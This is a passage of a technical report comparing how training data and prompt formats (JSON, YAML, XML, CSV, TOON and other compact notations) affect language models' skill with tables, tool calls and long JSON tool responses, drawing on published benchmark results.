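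To measure the effect of the extractor, Li, Gardner and colleagues first selected web pages that were likely to contain genuine data tables. They looked for header cells, a minimum size and a consistent number of columns, then used a classifier to exclude things like product lists and forum indexes. They ran all three extractors on these same pages. Each 7-billion-parameter model then trained on a mixture of 80% general web text and 20% table pages from one extractor. The test was WikiTableQuestions, with the tables presented in seven formats, and the score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

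| Extractor for the table pages | Text from the table pages | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resiliparse | 62 billion tokens | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | 59 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| jusText | 21 billion tokens | 1.6 |
| no table pages | none | 1.1 |

Resiliparse led Trafilatura by 8.2 points and jusText by 10.3. The model trained without table pages came last, despite training on twice as many tokens as the others. The ranking held when the researchers changed the share of table pages or the extractor for the general text. They lacked the budget to repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs enough times to measure chance variation. But in repeated runs of smaller models on a general benchmark, scores had a standard deviation of one point or less, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

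This is good evidence that the treatment of tables in training data affects a model's later skill with them, but it is less clear which part of the treatment matters. The model trained on Resiliparse's space-separated tables did best in every test format, including Markdown, the format Trafilatura produces. Keeping cell contents may therefore matter more than keeping the lines between cells. However, the extractors also differ in how much surrounding text they keep, and Li, Gardner and colleagues could not rule out that this difference explains the result.

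The benchmark has weaknesses too. Its tables come from Wikipedia, and the classifier learned to favour Wikipedia tables, so the models may have seen some of the test tables in training. All three extractors started from the same pages, but a model can't memorise a table that was deleted from its training data. The benchmark also tests whether models understand a table's meaning, so a model could improve a good deal without getting better at finding the cell in the third row and third column.

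A second experiment suggests that adding table pages late in training can help. DCLM-7B-8k, an open model, scored 5.0 on the table questions, while Llama 3 8B scored 29.3, although the two are similar on general benchmarks. The researchers replaced the last phase of DCLM-7B-8k's training with the 80–20 mixture, using Resiliparse for the table pages, and its score rose to 22.7. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 63.7% to 62.3%. Averaging the new weights with the old ones recovered part of that loss and kept nearly all of the gain.

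### An extractor that keeps the grid

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an extractor that preserves more of a table's structure. A small language model labels each block of a page as main content or not. A program then writes simple tables in Markdown, keeps tables with merged cells in HTML, and turns tables inside other tables into paragraphs.

They scored the extracted tables against human-checked versions with a measure called TEDS. It treats each table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other:

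TEDS = 1 − (number of changes) / (size of the larger tree)

The new extractor scored 0.739 for preserving structure, Trafilatura 0.341 and Resiliparse 0.023. Yet Resiliparse produced the best model in the comparison by Li, Gardner and colleagues. Both results can be right, because text with spaces between the cells has no table tree and so scores close to zero here even if every number is present, while a model can apparently still learn from the numbers.

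TEDS can also be too lenient. The stock list forms a tree of 25 parts (the table, four rows and 20 cells). Deleting the empty York cell puts two of the figures for nuts in the wrong columns, but it counts as a single change, so the score is still 0.96.

Ma and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text from the same two web snapshots, extracted with either their own tool or Trafilatura and filtered the same way. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 50.8% with the new extractor and 49.7% with Trafilatura. None of the benchmarks tests tables, so the result supports better extraction in general but doesn't show whether preserving a table's grid makes a model better at reading tables.

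### Training on several tool formats

In later training, developers often add large amounts of structured data rather than limiting it, because agents have to read tool definitions and write tool calls. Some developers prefer tags to JSON for the calls, partly because of the escaping problem, but a model trained on only one format may do badly when a developer uses another.

The K2 Team trained its models on nine combinations of formats for defining and calling tools. The definition, which gives a tool's name and arguments, could be in JSON, XML or Markdown. The call could be in JSON, XML or a version of XML that states the type of each value. Markdown and XML each made up 40% of the definitions, and plain XML made up half of the calls. The team wanted the models to learn what a tool does instead of overfitting to one syntax. *K2-Horizon* gives no score for a model trained on a single combination,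 so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

For search and general tool use, the team also changed the tools' names, the names and order of their arguments, and the way results came back to the model. It recorded several versions of each task. Because the names keep changing, a model can't rely on memory that a search tool takes an argument called `query` and has to read the definition.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* describes synthetic training sessions in which simulated email, calendar and other tools return JSON in the same form as the real ones. This is closer to the opposite of the K2 Team's approach. It should suit a model that will use those particular tools, while the K2 Team's approach should help more with unfamiliar ones. A direct comparison on new tools would show whether it does.

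Data quality also seems to matter. The K2 Team did few checks on its early tool data and later found calls to undeclared tools, mismatched names, and schemas that misled the model about which arguments it could use. The first models trained on this data often invented tool calls. The team now checks every call in the training data against the tool's schema and rejects examples with undeclared arguments or values of the wrong type, except for some recordings in which the model recovers from its error. Bad data seems to have caused the models' structural errors, but the team reports no error rates from before and after the checks, and other parts of the training also changed.

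Accuracy on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, rose from 74.65% to 76.98% without better training, after a fix to the program that wrote tool definitions in compact form. The program had sometimes left out fields that the original JSON schema defined elsewhere and included by reference. In an airline task, the model wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, because `dob` was missing from the definition it was given.

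### Rewarding valid JSON

The clearest evidence that training can improve how models write structured data comes from Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. They collected about 40,000 JSON schemas from public sources, used 36,960 for training and kept 3,746 for testing. In the first kind of task, the model had to write any document that satisfied a complex schema. The second kind added rules in plain language, such as a format for phone numbers. In the third, the model had to insert a string full of special characters into a given field and escape them correctly.

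In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours the ones that earn a higher reward. If attempt *i* earns *r*ᵢ and there are *K* attempts, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (*K* − 1)

A simple reward would be 1 for a valid document and 0 for anything else. But if all four attempts at a difficult schema fail, all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore used a validator that rewards the share of the output that is correct, even when the document as a whole doesn't parse. If four attempts earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the best has an advantage of about 0.53 and the worst about −0.53, although none is valid. (The full method also adds a score from a second, learned reward model.)

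These are the error rates on the test schemas, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Model and task | Before | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, complex schemas | 50.2% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, added rules | 72.7% | 54.5% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, escaping | 91.6% | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, complex schemas | 35.7% | 25.4% | 9.5% |
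| Llama 3.1 8B, added rules | 66.9% | 53.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, escaping | 88.0% | 39.4% | 30.1% |

Each row uses the same starting model, so the training almost certainly caused the improvement. Both trained models also did better overall than GPT-4o, which had no such training and failed 38.9% of the tasks on average.

The table is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues also taught the model to write comments about the structure as it generated JSON5, a variant of JSON that allows comments. The validator ignored these comments, but some of the gain may come from this written reasoning. The test schemas were new, but the tasks followed the same templates as in training, so the improvement would probably be smaller on unrelated work.

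The side effects were mixed. For the 8B model, accuracy on school mathematics with answers in JSON fell from 95.9% to 90.9%, while accuracy on a harder mathematics set rose from 85.6% to 88.0%. Fine-tuning on examples had cut accuracy on the harder set to 63.8%.

Escaping improved the most but remained the weakest skill for the 8B model. Both models still failed about three in ten escaping tasks after training on such tasks, so letting a serializer write the backslashes would be safer for models of this size.

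## Choosing between JSON, XML, YAML, CSV and compact formats

Models are familiar with JSON from training, but JSON uses many tokens for repeated keys and punctuation. Several developers have therefore designed compact formats for prompts. The most tested of these is TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation). A compact format saves tokens but may cause more errors, and published test results differ on how many more.

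### Three records in five formats

Suppose a warehouse stores three parts. The bin labels are text, although they look like numbers, and nobody has counted the nuts. In JSON:

```
{"items":[{"part":"bolt","bin":"07","qty":40},
          {"part":"nut","bin":"12","qty":null},
          {"part":"washer","bin":"31","qty":60}]}
```

In YAML:

```
items:
  - part: bolt
    bin: "07"
    qty: 40
  - part: nut
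    bin: "12"
    qty: null
  - part: washer
    bin: "31"
    qty: 60
```

In XML:

```
<items>
  <item><part>bolt</part><bin>07</bin><qty>40</qty></item>
  <item><part>nut</part><bin>12</bin><qty></qty></item>
  <item><part>washer</part><bin>31</bin><qty>60</qty></item>
</items>
```

In CSV:

```
part,bin,qty
bolt,07,40
nut,12,
washer,31,60
```

And in TOON:

```
items[3]{part,bin,qty}:
  bolt,"07",40
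  nut,"12",null
  washer,"31",60
```

For *n* records with *k* fields, JSON and YAML contain *nk* field names, XML contains 2*nk*, and CSV and TOON contain only *k*. For the three records with three fields here, the counts are 9, 18 and 3.

The formats also differ in what they leave implicit. Without the quotes, a YAML parser could turn the label 07 into the number 7. XML and CSV don't mark types, so the receiving program needs rules for reading 07 as text and 40 as a number, and for whether the empty quantity for nuts means "unknown" or an empty string. CSV can't nest values and has no place for the name `items`.

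TOON holds the same data as JSON and also includes the number of rows. But its table form only works for records that share the same fields and have simple values. For other data, it uses an indented layout much like YAML's, which repeats the keys.

### Token counts

The TOON project counted tokens for six formats with o200k_base, a tokenizer that GPT-5 uses. These are the totals for three flat datasets and three with nested or irregular records:

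| Format | Flat data | Nested or irregular data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSV | 63,997 | not possible |
| TOON | 67,778 | 227,830 |
| Compact JSON | 104,724 | 198,546 |
| YAML | 130,997 | 241,474 |
| Indented JSON | 164,452 | 291,711 |
| XML | 190,290 | 330,206 |

TOON uses 35% fewer tokens than compact JSON on flat data but 15% more on other data. The project reports larger savings because it compares TOON with indented JSON. In its reading test, TOON used 39.9% fewer tokens than indented JSON but only 11% fewer than compact JSON. Removing line breaks and spaces from JSON would therefore achieve most of the saving without a new format.

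The blog post *Comparing Structured Data Formats for LLMs* averaged token counts across the tokenizers of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and gpt-oss. CSV was again the shortest format for tables. Across all the data shapes, YAML took about 19% more tokens than compact JSON, and TOML, a configuration file format, took about 44% more.

Repeated keys cost less than they appear to. Nandakishore (2026), in *JTON*, describes an extension of JSON that writes column names once:

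```
{"items":[3: part, bin, qty; "bolt", "07", 40;
          "nut", "12", null; "washer", "31", 60]}
```

The paper estimates the saving for *n* rows and *k* columns as

Δ*T* = (*n* − 1) × *k* × (*t* + 3),

where *t* is the average number of tokens in a column name and 3 allows for punctuation. For 1,000 employee records with four columns, this predicts a saving of at least 15,984 tokens. The measured saving over compact JSON was 3,993, or about one token per value. The tokenizer probably merges most of the quotes, colons and commas, so removing them saves less than the formula assumes.

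Using fewer tokens doesn't speed up responses proportionally. *ONTO*, the notation with pipes between values, nearly halved the input for Qwen2.5-7B but shortened the total response time by only about 10%. According to TOON's documentation, some local set-ups may process compact JSON faster, even though it has more tokens.

### How well models read each format

The largest study found no overall difference in accuracy between formats. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) reports 9,649 trials with 11 models. In most trials, a model read a description of database tables in YAML, Markdown, JSON or a compact format, then wrote a query. When models searched for the description in files, accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with either JSON or the compact format. These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.484). McMillan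 calls the compact format TOON, but it is a custom variant with keywords such as `TABLE` and `COL`, so the result is weak evidence about standard TOON.

Individual models varied more. The gap between a model's best and worst format ranged from 1.6 points for GPT-5 mini to 20.1 for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON. However, each model answered only about 100 questions per format, once each. A model that gets 60% right could show a gap of around ten points by luck, so only Llama 4 Maverick's gap is clearly too large to be explained that way.

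This study also compared having models search for the description in files with putting all of it in the prompt. Searching lowered accuracy by 7.7 points for the open models as a group and raised it by 2.7 points for a group of closed ones. These figures are sometimes misreported as the effects of format on single models.

The TOON project ran its own reading test, so it had an interest in the result. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast each answered 209 questions:

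| Format | Correct answers out of 836 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOON | 639 | 76.4% |
| Indented JSON | 627 | 75.0% |
| YAML | 623 | 74.5% |
| Compact JSON | 616 | 73.7% |
| XML | 603 | 72.1% |

TOON's lead over indented JSON is 12 answers, too few to show that models read TOON better. A more recent TOON README claims only that the format matches JSON's accuracy.

Most of the errors had little to do with finding values. On questions asking for a value from a single record, accuracy was 99.6% with TOON and 99.3% with JSON, but it was 61.9% with both formats on questions about totals, averages and simple counts. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that these models can find values in TOON, but many of its questions mainly test arithmetic.

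TOON's stated row count is promoted as a way to help models notice missing rows. Five questions tested whether the four models could tell complete data from damaged data. The models answered 14 of 20 correctly with TOON, compared with 12 with JSON and 17 with XML, which states no count. Twenty answers per format are too few to settle whether the count helps, but these results don't support the claim.

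The project also ranks formats by accuracy per thousand tokens, which strongly favors short formats. By that measure, TOON would still tie with indented JSON if TOON's accuracy fell to 45%.

JTON's reading test had a similar result. Ten models each answered 35 questions in each format and scored 59.4% with JTON and 59.1% with compact JSON, a difference of one answer out of 350. With JTON, GPT-5.1 got three fewer answers right (8.6 points) and Kimi K2 got two more (5.7 points).

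ONTO gives each field one line and lists that field's values for every record:

```
Items[3]:
    part: bolt|nut|washer
    bin: `07`|`12`|`31`
    qty: 40||60
```

The bin for washers is the third value on another line, so a model has to match values by position. GPT-5.4 mini answered all 20 lookup questions about sensor data correctly, with 50 records in each prompt, even though matching by position seems likely to cause counting errors. The paper measured token savings of 46–51% over JSON with 1,000 records, using the cl100k_base tokenizer, but did not test reading accuracy at that size.

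### Writing in a format the model hardly knows

Writing is a harder test of a new format, because the model has to produce the syntax as well as recognize it. Masciari, Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?*, gave eight open models 50 tasks for each standard format and repeated every task in TOON. The prompts included TOON's rules. The score gives 20% of its weight to whether the output parses and 80% to the share of required keys and values that are present:

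| Format | Output tokens | TOON, same tasks | Score | TOON, same tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSON | 296 | 218 | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| YAML | 276 | 234 | 0.872 | 0.504 |
| XML | 473 | 239 | 0.563 | 0.389 |

TOON used 26% fewer tokens than JSON, but only 63% of its outputs parsed, compared with 99% for JSON. If a program discards failed outputs and retries, and each attempt has the same chance of success, these averages imply that TOON uses more tokens per usable document than JSON, about 346 (218 / 0.63) compared with about 299.

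Scores differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.779 in JSON and 0.045 in TOON, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.808 and 0.819. Larger models generally did better with TOON, so the strongest models of December 2026 may well write it reliably, but this study tested no closed models.

Masciari and colleagues also report that TOON cut carbon emissions by 83% compared with JSON. This figure is hard to believe, because they estimated emissions from the number of output tokens, which fell by only 26%, and TOON outputs took slightly longer to generate.

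*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* shows how much the shape of the data matters. In this test by Matveev, 21 models wrote four documents ten times each, in plain JSON, in JSON with constrained decoding and in TOON. A model that made a mistake could try up to three repairs. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, followed by the average number of tokens, which includes prompts and repairs:

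| Document | Plain JSON | Constrained JSON | TOON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of users | 94.8%; 1,078 | 92.9%; 556 | 90.5%; 840 |
| Order with items | 81.9%; 1,746 | 78.6%; 1,255 | 74.3%; 1,585 |
| Invoice | 90.0%; 1,723 | 87.6%; 1,349 | 0.0%; 3,626 |
| Company hierarchy | 18.6%; 3,575 | 21.9%; 2,592 | 0.0%; 2,567 |

TOON came close to JSON's accuracy on the list and the order but failed completely on the other two documents. All 210 first attempts at the invoice were wrong, even those from models that wrote the JSON version perfectly, though repairs raised accuracy to 52.4%. Such uniform failure on the first attempt suggests that the instructions or the example misled the models. The prompt used one general example for all four documents, and an example closer to the invoice might have helped.

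The token counts for plain JSON also need care because one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, used 37,705 tokens without ever producing a correct document, compared with 2,772 for the model that used the fewest. Its high count probably explains much of TOON's apparent token saving on the list of users. Constrained JSON used fewer tokens than TOON on every document except the company hierarchy, where the two were almost equal.

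JTON did much better in its own paper's writing test. Twelve models converted JSON tables to JTON, and all 144 outputs parsed. This task was easier than Matveev's because the models already had the data in JSON and no table was larger than eight rows by five columns. The test also checked whether the values were right, but the paper reports only the share of outputs that parsed.

The format can affect the content of an answer even when the syntax is correct. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave less varied answers in JSON and XML than in plain text, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect over the whole set of prompts. When asked to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain chat and 64% of the time in JSON. For tasks that need varied answers, such as brainstorming or generating test data, a developer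 could collect the answers as plain text and convert them afterwards.

### Compact formats inside agents

An agent reads tool definitions, writes calls and reads the results, so it can use a compact format at each step. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested TOON and TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation) in this setting. TRON defines a set of fields once and then refers to it by a short name:

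```
class A: part,bin,qty

{"items":[A("bolt","07",40),A("nut","12",null),A("washer","31",60)]}
```

The study tested two compact formats, TOON and TRON, on four benchmarks with four open-weight models, running Qwen3-32B both with and without reasoning. In the first experiment, the models read tool definitions and results in the compact format but still wrote their calls in JSON. Total tokens fell by 2–18% with TOON and 0–27% with TRON, depending on the model. Average accuracy fell by up to 9 points with TOON, while TRON's effect ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14.

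Those averages understate the worst results. JSON accuracy on MCP-Universe, one of the benchmarks, was below 10% for every model, so there was hardly any accuracy to lose there. On BFCL, the benchmark of function calls, where the models did well with JSON, the losses were much larger:

| Model | JSON | TOON input | TRON input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 88.8% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
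| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 93.0% | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 93.3% | 63.1% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 82.7% | 51.1% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.5% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

The largest token saving in the study was 27%, which Qwen3-32B achieved with TRON and without reasoning. It depends heavily on BFCL, where the model used 60% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell by nearly 44 points. The saving isn't worth that loss of accuracy, and Kutschka and Geiger are too generous in calling TRON a drop-in replacement for JSON.

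Mistral's accuracy on MCPToolBenchPP, a benchmark with many tools, rose from about 8% by 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that shorter tool definitions give the model less irrelevant text to attend to, but they didn't test this.

In the second experiment, the models also wrote their calls in the compact format. Most combinations of model and format scored close to zero on tasks that required several calls at once. In longer tasks, a call that failed to parse led to another round of reasoning, which used more tokens. Switching Qwen3-32B with reasoning to TOON reduced the share of MCP-Universe tasks it solved from 5.7% to 1.1% and increased its token use by 41%.

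### The cost of explaining a format

A prompt doesn't need to explain JSON, but it usually needs rules and an example for a new format. If the explanation takes *P* tokens and the format saves *s* tokens per record, the format reduces the total token count only when there are more than *P*/*s* records.

Explaining ONTO in the prompt takes about 200 tokens, and each sensor record is about 37 tokens shorter than in JSON, so ONTO uses fewer tokens overall once there are six records. JTON saves only about four tokens per employee record over compact JSON, so it would take about 50 records to offset an explanation of the same length. Both figures assume that the model makes no more mistakes than it does with JSON and that every prompt includes the explanation.

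The tokens used to explain TOON in the prompt matter most when the output is short. In Matveev's test, Qwen3-235B used 2,772 tokens to write the four documents in JSON and 4,715 in TOON, including repairs. It eventually got all four right in both formats. Masciari and colleagues left prompts out of their token counts, so their figures favour TOON more than a count of all billed tokens would.

Explaining a format to a model doesn't guarantee more accurate reading. When ONTO was explained to GPT-5.4 mini, its score on counting questions rose from 15% to 40% for sensor data but fell from 25% to 15% for server data. Each score comes from only 20 runs, and scores on these questions were also low with JSON.

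An unfamiliar format can add overhead even when the prompt doesn't include an explanation of it. In McMillan's study, agents searched files for text patterns. When a search failed because they didn't know the compact format, they tried patterns from other formats. McMillan calls this the "grep tax", after the search program grep. In a post about the paper's first version, Willison (2026) quotes a penalty of 740% over YAML for a database with 10,000 tables. The revised version of 12 February dropped that figure, so the size of the penalty on large files is uncertain.

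### Which format has evidence behind it

These studies disagree largely because they test different things. Most of the favourable results for compact formats come from models reading regular records, and the worst come from smaller models writing nested documents or calling tools. The baseline matters too, because any compact format looks better when compared with indented JSON.

Compact JSON is the best-supported choice for nested data and for anything a model has to write. It takes fewer tokens than TOON on nested data, and many constrained decoding tools support it. Indentation may help a model follow deep nesting, but in the TOON project's test, models gave only 11 more correct answers out of 836 with indentation than with compact JSON.

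CSV takes the fewest tokens for flat tables that a model only has to read, but the prompt needs to make the data types clear. It is probably riskier when many cells are empty, because a model may lose count of the commas.

YAML did as well as any format in McMillan's reading test and slightly better than JSON on the short documents that Masciari and colleagues used. It did much worse in *Comparing Structured Data Formats for LLMs*, where DeepSeek V3 had to select parts of a nested document and reproduce them. A model writing YAML has to keep the indentation right throughout. The test covered only one model and five documents of each size, so it is a reason to be cautious about long YAML outputs but doesn't show that YAML is worse in general.

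XML is the longest of these formats, and the reading tests don't show that it consistently improves accuracy. In the TOON project's test, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with XML (205 of 209), but GPT-5 nano scored lowest with it (169, compared with 190 with TOON). A better reason to use XML is that long passages of code or text don't need the backslashes that JSON requires.

TOON is reasonable for large, regular tables in a prompt when CSV won't do, such as when types matter or the table is part of a larger document. JTON and ONTO suit similar data, but the only tests of them in this report come from their own developers. TRON may be worth trying when an agent has many tools with similar definitions. Since the same format can help one model and badly hurt another, a developer should compare it with compact JSON on the actual model and data. The token count should include the explanation of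 the format, failed calls and repairs.

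## Reading a long document directly or writing code to parse it

A model can get information from a long document in any format either by reading the text in its prompt or by writing a short program to parse it. The program uses a real parser to handle brackets and escapes, but writing it correctly still requires knowing which fields to use and what they contain.

### One question answered both ways

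Take this list of parts:

```
{"parts":[
  {"part":"bolt","price":"USD 4.10","stock":{"Leeds":40,"York":12}},
  {"part":"nut","price":"USD 0.95","stock":{"Leeds":25}},
  {"part":"washer","price":"USD 12.00","stock":{"Leeds":60,"York":31}},
  {"part":"screw","price":"USD 5.50","stock":{"Leeds":18,"York":9}}]}
```

The total York stock of parts that cost less than USD 10 is 21, from 12 bolts and 9 screws, if the missing figure for nuts counts as zero.

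A model that reads the document directly has to check every record. If it skips the screws, it answers 12, and the answer doesn't show that a record is missing. The risk of an error grows with the length of the list. At 99% accuracy per record, with independent errors, a model gets all 100 records in a list right only 37% of the time.

A program never skips a record, but it can make the same mistake on all of them:

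```
total = 0
for p in data["parts"]:
    price = int(re.sub(r"\D", "", p["price"]))
    if price < 10:
        total += p["stock"].get("York", 0)
```

The third line deletes every character that isn't a digit, including the decimal point, so USD 4.10 becomes 410. No price is then below 10, so the program returns 0 without an error. A program that required every part to have a York figure would stop at the nuts, which would at least show that something is wrong.

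### 1,298 questions about real tool responses

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of the two methods in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* They collected JSON responses from six online services covering hotel searches, hotel rooms, car rentals, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. Average response length ranged from about 24,000 characters for car rentals to 74,000 for filings.

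From 50 templates they made 580 extraction questions, which ask for the value under a key, 394 filtering questions, which ask for every entry that meets a condition, and 324 aggregation questions, which combine entries, for example by counting them. Fifteen models answered by both methods, with the full response in the prompt each time. These are exact-match scores for six of them:

| Model | Extraction, read | Extraction, code | Filtering, read | Filtering, code | Aggregation, read | Aggregation, code |
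| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 72.6% | 44.4% | 63.7% | 46.0% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 90.3% | 80.9% | 32.2% | 64.0% | 61.1% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2% | 84.8% | 41.6% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 79.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 81.9% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 23.1% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 30.9% | 78.3% | 0.0% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 88.6% |

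Direct reading was better than code at extraction for 10 of the 15 models. Kate and colleagues report that code was better overall for 13 models, and better at filtering and aggregation for all 15. The detailed scores in their appendix differ slightly. Without a schema in the prompt, code was better overall for 12 models, and better at both filtering and aggregation for all but Mixtral and the small Granite model. With a schema, code was better overall for 14 models, and better at filtering and aggregation for all 15.

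GPT-oss-120B's zero on filtering probably reflects the form of its answers, since a model that can count entries well enough to score 58.3% on aggregation can presumably find at least some entries that meet a condition. Exact match penalizes extra words, and models added more of them when reading than when writing code. On about 500 questions where the right answer averaged 6 characters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote 1,044 on average. Part of the advantage of code is therefore that a program returns only the value. That helps if another program needs the answer, but it is weak evidence of how well the model read the data.

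Asking models to reason step by step can also shift the comparison towards direct reading. Kate and colleagues measured this with a more lenient score, which accepts any answer that contains the right one. Without reasoning instructions, direct reading beat code for 5 of the 15 models on aggregation and 6 on filtering. With them, those numbers rose to 10 and 8. The lenient score favours long answers, but "always use code for filtering and aggregation" is still too strong a rule given these results.

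The code prompt may also have lowered the scores for code. Its instructions were to clean numeric strings by removing non-numeric characters and converting the rest to integers. A model that follows them literally also removes the decimal point, and so makes the mistake of turning USD 4.10 into 410.

### Errors of structure

Kate and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. One common error was picking the right key in the wrong record, such as the floor area of a different hotel room. In another example, flight 1406 was the first leg of a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a stop in Helsinki. Asked where the flight arrives, the model answered Stockholm (`ARN`), the arrival airport of the whole trip, instead of Helsinki (`HEL`). Both values are stored under the key `arrivalAirport`, one level of nesting apart.

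Similar key names also caused errors. The response about hotel rooms has the keys `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, each with a different value. Writing code doesn't solve this problem, because a model can choose the wrong key in a program just as easily as when reading the document directly.

Depth seems to matter less. Kate and colleagues grouped Claude Sonnet 4's results by the depth of the answer and found no clear relation with accuracy for either method. With both methods, the errors came from the model confusing similar places in the document, much as models swap similar paths when they write nested JSON.

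### Errors of length and position

To test the effect of length, Kate and colleagues merged records into JSON documents of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens and asked the models to read them directly. Accuracy generally fell as the documents grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. Merging records makes a document longer and also repeats the same keys in more places, which models can confuse, so the drop combines both effects.

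Another test kept the length at 80,000 tokens and moved the record with the answer through eight positions. The models did better when the record was near the end. Accuracy varied by 5% across positions for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral Large. Because the length and the records stayed the same, this is clearer evidence that part of the problem is finding the record.

In an older test from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a flat JSON object of random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Several models of that time showed a different pattern, doing worst when the key was in the middle. The task required only extraction, with no nesting or similar field names, so it doesn't measure filtering or whether models put values in the wrong record.

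Cutting a response down to the relevant part reduces both kinds of error. Kate and colleagues used the code that produced the correct answers to decide which fields to keep, which shortened the average response from 60,968 characters to 5,056. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model, with gains for both code and direct reading. A program is as accurate on a long file as on a short one, so the gain for code suggests that the models had trouble choosing the right fields in the full response. These gains are an upper limit because nobody has the correct code in advance.

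Trimming doesn't always help much with JSON. *RECON* (2026) tests questions about long case files, available as both prose and JSON records. Keeping only the evidence relevant to a question raised accuracy from 17.8% to 38.4% with prose, but by only 4.7 points with JSON. Models given only the relevant evidence still scored 20.5 points higher with JSON than with prose. In this case, JSON's explicit structure apparently provided much of the benefit that trimming would otherwise have provided.

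### How many records the answer needs

A question can also be harder because the model has to consider every record, even when the document is the same length. Jain and Velingker (2026) isolated this effect in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, using word lists of about 128,000 tokens. They asked models to find a run of words that met certain conditions, then asked for all such runs. Each list contained exactly one such run, so both questions had the same answer. Most models did much worse when asked for all runs, although Claude Opus 4.6 did better.

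Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, found a similar effect in logs of an agent's actions. With the complete log in the prompt, direct reading gave the right count for every log with 14 relevant events, but for only 80% of logs with 53 such events.

They also had the model write a small query, which a program ran over the whole log. In a diagnostic test with Qwen3-32B, adding the program's result to the prompt raised accuracy by 16 points on short logs and 33 on long ones when the answer combined many events. When the answer combined few events, accuracy rose by 2 points on short logs and fell by 5 on long ones. This matches the split between aggregation and extraction in the tool-response study. The largest group of remaining errors came from queries that selected the wrong events, which more accurate counting can't fix.

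### Telling the model what the fields contain

A schema can keep a model from making some wrong assumptions about fields. In the tool-response study, adding one to the prompt raised the scores of 14 of the 15 models when they wrote code and barely changed the score of the other. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 62.4% to 74.3%, and GPT-oss-120B reached 83.2%, the best overall score in the exact-match comparison. When the models read the response directly, the schema helped only six of them and slightly or moderately lowered the scores of the rest. A model that reads the values directly may not gain much from a description of their types, and the schema makes the prompt longer.

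A schema doesn't always contain enough information to write a working parser. It may list a price as a string without showing that every value starts with "USD". Kate and colleagues therefore compared code-writing prompts that contained the schema alone, the schema with a shortened response, and the schema with the full response. The shortened response kept one element of every list to show the structure and some sample values. The full response gave the best results, followed by the shortened one.

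Samples matter most when the full response doesn't fit. Kate and colleagues excluded about 20% of the responses they collected from their test because they were too long for a 65,000-token context window. The longest set of company filings had nearly five million characters. At four characters per token, that is about 1.2 million tokens, more than even the 1.05 million that GPT-5.6 Sol accepts. A program can still process such a file if the sample is representative. If only the ten-thousandth record lacks a York figure, one sample record won't show that.

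Some software already has the model write parsing code. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) has a component that prompts the model to write a short Python function, runs it on the JSON response and passes on only the result. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* advises developers to document the fields and types a tool returns so the model can write correct parsing code. In its example, a program checks more than 2,000 expense items to find who exceeded a travel budget and returns only the two or three names to the model. On complex research tasks, the method cut average token use by 37%. Anthropic considers it less useful for quick lookups with small responses, where the study by Kate and colleagues also supports direct reading.

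### Results for newer models

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are well behind the best models of December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tool-response test with newer ones. The closest substitute is probably Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MongoBench*. They gave four models small collections of JSON documents and a filter written for MongoDB, a database that stores such documents. The models had to name every document that the filter selects, first by reading and then with a tool that runs filters:

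| Model | Reading | Reading with a sheet of rules | Running the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
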